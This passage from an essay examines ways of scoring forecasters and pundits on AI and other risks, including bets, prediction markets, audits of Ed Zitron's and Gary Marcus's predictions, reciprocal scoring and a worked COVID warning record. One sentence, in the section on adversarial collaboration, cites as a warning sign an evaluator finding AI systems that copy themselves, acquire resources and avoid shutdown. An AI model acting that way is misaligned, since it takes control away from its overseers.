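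Both sides cited scores that can change even when the forecasts stay the same. The superforecasters' published score fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although they had made no new forecasts, because the scale depends on how hard the whole pool of questions is. Dominus recommends that everyone's scores be published alongside the score a forecaster would get by copying the market price. That would be a good rule for human experts too, because a commentator who repeats the consensus may have an excellent record, and readers need to know what she added to the consensus.

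### Public bets

To bet, two people must agree on a claim, a date and a judge. The odds they accept also limit how likely or unlikely each can sincerely think the claim is. At the end of 2024 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, bet Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, on ten difficult tasks. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000.

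On those terms, Brundage expects to make money only if he thinks AI has more than a 91% chance of succeeding (20,000 divided by 22,000). Marcus expects to make money if he thinks the chance is any lower, so he could have accepted the bet while thinking that AI would probably succeed. The bet therefore shows that Brundage was very confident, but it reveals much less about what Marcus believed.

The terms of a bet can also decide the result. The writer Freddie deBoer proposed a bet about AI that he would lose if even one of many conditions failed. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten thought several might fail for reasons unrelated to AI. With ten independent conditions, each 95% likely to hold if AI changed nothing, deBoer would still lose about 40% of the time in that world. Winning such a bet would be impressive, but losing it would be little evidence that he was wrong about AI.

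One bet is also a very small sample. In 1980 the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who had predicted mass famine, bet the economist Julian Simon that five metals would become more expensive over ten years. They became cheaper, and Ehrlich paid $576.07. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010) found in *Luck or Skill?* that Ehrlich would have won in most ten-year periods since 1900, though people still cite his loss as a victory for optimism. He deserves less sympathy for saying in 1971, as Luu recalls, that he would take even money that England would not exist in 2000. He later conceded that he would have lost, but added that England was having "all kinds of problems".

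People who refuse to bet may dislike gambling or be short of money, so a refusal is weak evidence that they don't believe what they say. Offering a specific bet is slightly better evidence that they do believe it. The programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have general AI by the end of 2025. He defined general AI as an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as competently as he could. The prediction was clear enough for *2025 in AI predictions* to mark it false.

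### Prediction markets

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed amount, such as $1, if an event happens. If a contract trades at 7 cents, traders as a group treat the event as about 7% likely, and anyone who thinks 20% is closer can expect to profit by buying. Zucker reports that two of the largest markets, Polymarket and Kalshi, have been well calibrated over tens of thousands of questions. He argues that markets give people a private reward for being right about unlikely dangers.

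But that reward would have gone to traders, and Piper's difficulty was what her readers and editors would think of her. A market could have helped her indirectly by giving her a number to cite, because a reporter can more easily print a market estimate of 10% than her own opinion that something could be terrible.

Markets are less reliable at the low probabilities that matter most here. Suppose an event has a 1% chance of happening within a year, but its contract trades at 4 cents. A trader can bet against it by paying 96 cents for a contract that pays $1 if the event doesn't happen. On average she gets back 99 cents, a return of about 3%. If a government bond pays 4%, she has no reason to correct the price unless the market also pays interest on her stake.

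A contract on human extinction has a worse problem, because nobody would be left to collect if it happened. Metaculus users compete for points instead of money, but Zucker notes that points would be equally useless after extinction. Users can still gain by guessing how the odds will move in the meantime. The organisers of the question on AI's five possible futures ask people to state their true beliefs.

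One solution is to pay the pessimist first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that AI may kill everyone. If humanity survives to 2030, Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation. The bet is in effect a loan. If Yudkowsky could otherwise have borrowed the $100 at 2% above inflation, he would owe about $129 in 2030, so he would expect to gain from the bet only if he thinks the chance of extinction is above 35%. If the best rate he could get was 5.5% above inflation, he would expect to gain even if he thinks the chance is tiny. Observers can therefore infer his beliefs from the bet only if they know the rate at which he could borrow.

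### Luu's audit of Ed Zitron

Few commentators enter tournaments or make bets, so critics have to go back over what they wrote. Luu, a programmer, did this for Ed Zitron, who writes a popular newsletter attacking the AI industry. Luu had seen a Reddit post mocking Zitron's predictions and couldn't tell whether its writer had chosen them fairly. So he asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions, without telling it to favour right or wrong ones, and read the posts it found. He dropped predictions that ChatGPT had misread, that nothing could disprove, or that were bound to come true.

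This is better than choosing from memory, but ChatGPT's list isn't a random sample either. It may include too many predictions that people argued about online, and people argue most about the ones that failed.

Some of the failures are clear regardless of the sample. Google forecast that its AI system Gemini would have 500 million users by the end of the year. Zitron called the number so unrealistic that Google's chief executive should have been fired for it. Gemini reached 750 million. In November 2024 he also called Meta "kind of a dying company", but its revenue grew from $135 billion in 2023 to $201 billion in 2025.

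Calling Meta "dying" sets no deadline, and Luu admits that a defender could say it just hasn't died yet. He therefore also examines the reasoning behind the claim. Zitron had relied on an outside firm's estimate that Facebook was losing users, which Luu says was an outlier that contradicted Meta's own figures. Zitron had also claimed that Google was desperate enough to push AI into everything, which would have been an easy way to reach 500 million users.

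A third case shows how an auditor's choices can change the count. The Reddit post marked Zitron wrong for predicting that OpenAI would collapse within 12 to 24 months. Luu checked and found that Zitron had said OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money, and it did raise more. The prediction was literally correct, but Luu left it out because a company that spends more than it earns has to either raise money or collapse.

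Suppose a commentator makes ten bold predictions at 99% and all of them fail, then adds 990 statements that can't be false. His average Brier score is 0.0098, which looks excellent. His percentage of correct predictions, 99%, would look even better to most readers.

Zitron's contempt is harder to turn into a probability. Luu would read some of his predictions as expressing 99.9999% confidence or more, given the wording. Zitron's logarithmic penalty for his Gemini prediction is 13.8 if he meant 99.9999%, but 2.3 if he meant 90%. The Brier scores are much closer, at about 1 and 0.81. An auditor can therefore say that Zitron was wrong about Gemini, but can't say how overconfident he was without guessing the probability he meant.

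Luu also says that his own post almost certainly contains errors, because reading a long stream of bad arguments makes him careless. After publication, a reader pointed out that he had mistaken a prediction about GPT-4.5 for one about GPT-5, and he corrected the error. He partly blames Zitron's vague writing for the confusion.

A commentator can escape this kind of audit by making predictions without dates. Luu quotes Zitron's later remark that it "isn't super useful to attach things to time", and thinks Zitron made fewer dated claims afterwards. *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron's Predictions Been?* describes a Vanity Fair interview in which Zitron answered a single question about his misses by saying he had learned a lot in the two years since 2024. The audit found wrong predictions from as late as November 2025, and most of his later ones either couldn't be tested or hadn't yet come due.

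Zitron could still be right that some AI companies are badly overvalued. Luu says he cares more about what the technology can do, and that a company's collapse wouldn't undo those capabilities. Someone deciding whether to buy shares would want a separate audit of Zitron's financial claims, which Luu also found to be wrong so far.

### Habryka's audit of Gary Marcus

In March 2024 Marcus posted seven predictions for the year. In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, Marcus (2025) judged all seven "pretty much right on the money", with a possible caveat for o3, the model OpenAI had announced in December but not released. He then asked Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, to check them. Habryka wrote the opposite of each prediction and asked which version better described what had happened.

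| Prediction for 2024 | Habryka's credit | What they disagreed about |
|---|---|---|
| 7–10 models at GPT-4's level | 0.35 | Habryka counted more than 20 |
| No massive advance (no GPT-5, or a disappointing one) | 0 | Whether o1 and o3 were a massive advance |
| Price wars | 1 | – |
| Very little protection from competitors | 0.8 | – |
| No robust solution to hallucinations (invented facts) | 1 | – |
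| Modest lasting adoption by companies | 0 | Whether trying AI counts as adopting it |
| Modest profits, split 7–10 ways | 0.1 | Whether Nvidia's profits count |
| Total | 3.25 out of 7 | |

Marcus called this uncharitable. He said that only about two such models existed when he predicted seven to ten, and that people had been surprised to hear they would become common. He also thought he deserved credit for saying GPT-5 wouldn't arrive soon, when practically everybody thought it would. He accused Habryka of inventing his own definition of profit, and said that companies' experiments with AI often came to nothing.

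Both men had the same facts about 2024, and most of the gap between the scores of 3.25 and 7 comes from vague wording. "No massive advance (no GPT-5, or a disappointing one)" could be a prediction about AI in general or about GPT-5 alone. If o3 was a massive advance, the prediction is false on the first reading but true on the second. Several readers suggested partial credit, and Habryka agreed that 0.2 would be reasonable. "Modest lasting adoption" could mean that adoption is modest and lasts, or that only a modest part of it lasts. Half credit for the prediction about advances and full credit for the one about adoption would raise the total from 3.25 to 4.75.

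Marcus made a simpler mistake in predicting the number of models. He gave an upper limit, which turned out to be too low. He would have been right if he had said "seven or more".

How bold Marcus's predictions were depends on whom he is compared with. One reader said that people in Habryka's circle had expected dozens of GPT-4-level models since the middle of 2023, so his forecast of seven to ten looked timid to them. He compares better on GPT-5. In January 2024 a prediction market gave a 76% chance that OpenAI would release it within the year. If he had put the chance of no release at 90%, against the market's 24%, the result would have favoured him by 3.75 to 1. But his prediction also allowed for a disappointing GPT-5, which made it safer than the one he later wanted credit for.

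Marcus's next set of predictions, for 2025, was easier to grade. He sorted them by confidence, and one of the most confident was that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks in his bet with Brundage by the end of the year. *2025 in AI predictions* marked this correct. But *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* criticises him for statements about what current models can't do. Both assessments could be fair, since someone can predict the coming year well while underrating what already exists. This means a critic can get the verdict they want by choosing which kind of statement to check.

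### Grading oneself

People who grade their own predictions face the same choices, with more reason to be lenient. The futurist Ray Kurzweil claimed that 86% of his predictions had come true. Of 147, he counted 115 as correct and another 12 as essentially correct because they were only a year or two off. Luu graded the same predictions and found that 7% had come true. Excluding the 12 near misses lowers Kurzweil's figure only to 78%, so he and Luu must have interpreted the predictions very differently.

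The State of AI Report, an annual review by an investor, grades its predictions more carefully, publishing its grading rules and a justification for each verdict. Of 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. That is a hit rate of 48%, or 57% if partly right predictions get half credit. The report doesn't give probabilities for its predictions, so it is hard to say whether 48% is good. It would be excellent if most people had given the predictions a 10% chance, but poor if most people had thought them nearly certain.

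### Do bold calls without numbers count?

Yudkowsky has said that he has a good track record on AI because some of his broad expectations came true. A critic replied that "track record" should mean a long series of scored forecasts, like those on Metaculus. The same critic then shared an essay that called Yudkowsky's record mixed at best, citing old statements that were just as impossible to score. One of Yudkowsky's defenders objected that the critic was apparently counting vague failures but not vague successes.

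The defender was right that the same standard has to apply to both. The critic answered that anyone who claims to have anticipated events well invites people to bring up the times he didn't. That is also fair, but it only justifies citing those failures in reply, not using them to score his forecasting.

Bold claims without numbers often provide very little evidence of a forecaster's skill. If someone says an advance is "unlikely" and it happens, his forecast scores 300 times better on likelihood if he meant 30% than if he meant 0.1%. His admirers will assume he meant 30%, and his opponents will assume 0.1%. The broader the claim, the more important it also is to check who else was making it at the time, as *Did LessWrong call covid-19 early* did for the rationalists.

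The defender also argued that a hundred forecasts about benchmarks would supply only 1% to 10% of the evidence about whose reasoning on advanced AI to trust. That estimate seems too low for people who claim to understand where the technology is going, but it gets some support from the 2022 tournament, which found no link between short-run accuracy and long-term views. The rest of the evidence has to come from arguments, and readers can check an argument only if the commentator has said which observations would count against it.

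### Questions that resolve too late

For some questions, everyone who answers will be dead before the result is known. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad, Mellers and Tetlock, 2021) proposes rewarding people for predicting what another group of skilled forecasters will say. If the two groups can't communicate, the best way to predict the other group's answer is to think carefully about the question itself. When the researchers tried this on questions with known answers, people were about as accurate as those scored on the real outcomes. The researchers then had teams of superforecasters use the method to estimate how many covid deaths various policies would prevent, which couldn't be checked against any death count.

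The method works only if careful people are right on average. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI has a 12% chance of causing extinction but knows that the other group will say 1%. She gets the best score by saying 1%. The scoring deliberately creates the incentive to follow the crowd that Scharfstein and Stein described. Organisers can reduce this problem by asking for her own estimate separately, but then nothing rewards her for getting it right.

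In adversarial collaboration, another approach, opponents design a test together before they see the results. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) describes an attempt by the Forecasting Research Institute with 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. After weeks of discussion, the worried group's median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was about 20% and the sceptics' was about 0.1%, hardly closer than at the start. They did better at finding early indicators, events by 2030 that ought to change people's minds. One of the best was an independent evaluator finding that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

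An indicator commits people in both directions. Suppose someone gives extinction a 12% chance, thinks there is a 40% chance that the indicator will appear by 2030, and says she would then raise her estimate to 24%. Her present estimate has to equal the average of her two future ones:

$$0.4\times 24\% + 0.6\times x = 12\%,\qquad\text{so}\qquad x=4\%.$$

She must therefore drop to 4% if the indicator doesn't appear. Someone who would become more worried if it appeared, but no less worried if it didn't, is reasoning inconsistently. A sceptic who says that neither result would change his mind is consistent, but he has to propose another indicator or admit that nothing before the catastrophe could persuade him.

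### Judging the method or the result

Employers who want better forecasts can ask people to justify how they reached their judgements, or evaluate them on whether they were right. In laboratory experiments, Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996), in *Effects of Procedural and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Quality*, found that asking people to justify their process could improve their calibration. Evaluating them on results made their answers more erratic but no better. One likely reason is that people who fear a bad result try harder without knowing what to do differently.

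Chang and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and Adaptive Performance under Uncertainty*, got a different result over a longer period. In a ten-month tournament, they randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to be accountable for their methods, their results, both or neither. All three accountable groups beat the group accountable for neither. Forecasters judged by results were more accurate than those judged by methods, and the gap grew over time. Those judged by methods shared more useful knowledge, which helped people who read their explanations. Forecasters judged by both were more accurate than those judged by methods alone and shared knowledge better than those judged by results alone.

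These findings are consistent with each other if people need feedback to learn from results. Forecasters in the tournament saw many questions resolve and could adjust, while people in a short experiment had little chance to. An official who works on pandemics may see only one in her career, so in that part of her job she is more like the people in the experiment. Judging her by the latest disaster also risks accountability ping-pong. Her superiors should judge her pandemic work by her methods, and her work on the ordinary outbreaks that come every year by its results.

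Forecasters can also fake their methods. An official who knows that an inquiry will read her files can fill them with scenarios and caveats that never affected her advice. Recording probabilities with dates makes this harder, because a forecast that stays at 5% through months of alarming news shows that she wasn't using the analysis in the files.

### A worked record

A commentator could avoid most of these problems by publishing a short record with each warning. A journalist in Piper's position could have written the example below on 6 February 2020. Its probabilities and costs are illustrative.

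| Entry | What the journalist writes |
|---|---|
| Claim | WHO will report more than 100,000 deaths from the new coronavirus |
| Date | By 31 December 2020 |
| Probability | 10%, allowing for whatever governments do |
| Recommended action | Buy two weeks' worth of food that you would eat anyway |
| Assumed costs | $20 of trouble per household, to prevent a tenth of a $5,000 loss |
| Worth doing above | 4% |
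| Early indicator | Sustained spread in a country outside China by 15 March (40% likely). My estimate becomes 22% if this happens and 2% if it doesn't |
| Miss | Deaths pass 100,000 after I have dropped below 4% and withdrawn the advice |
| False alarm | The year ends with 100,000 deaths or fewer, and I never withdrew the advice |

The 4% comes from dividing the $20 cost by the $500 of harm that the food would prevent. A reader who lives alone on a farm can use a smaller loss and reach a different decision without disputing the forecast. The probability allows for governments' responses so that the journalist can't excuse a false alarm by saying her warning worked. If she wants credit for prevention, she should add a second probability that assumes governments do nothing.

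By choosing an indicator, she decides in advance when she will change her mind, which the officials of 1976 never did. If the virus hadn't spread outside China by the middle of March, her estimate would have fallen to 2%, and she would have told readers to stop buying extra food. But by then it was spreading in Italy, Iran and South Korea, and the year's death toll was about 1.8 million.

Her original forecast gets a Brier score of 0.81, only a little better than the 1 that Vox's "No" would get, but her warning was not a miss. If the virus had died out, the same forecast would have scored 0.01, and her readers would have wasted $20 each.

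Over ten such warnings she should expect about one disaster and three false alarms. In the other six, no disaster would occur, and she would already have withdrawn the advice. Households that followed all ten would spend $200 and avoid $500 of harm in the one disaster, so the advice would still be good. Readers would find that easier to believe if her editor printed the results of all her earlier warnings under each new one.
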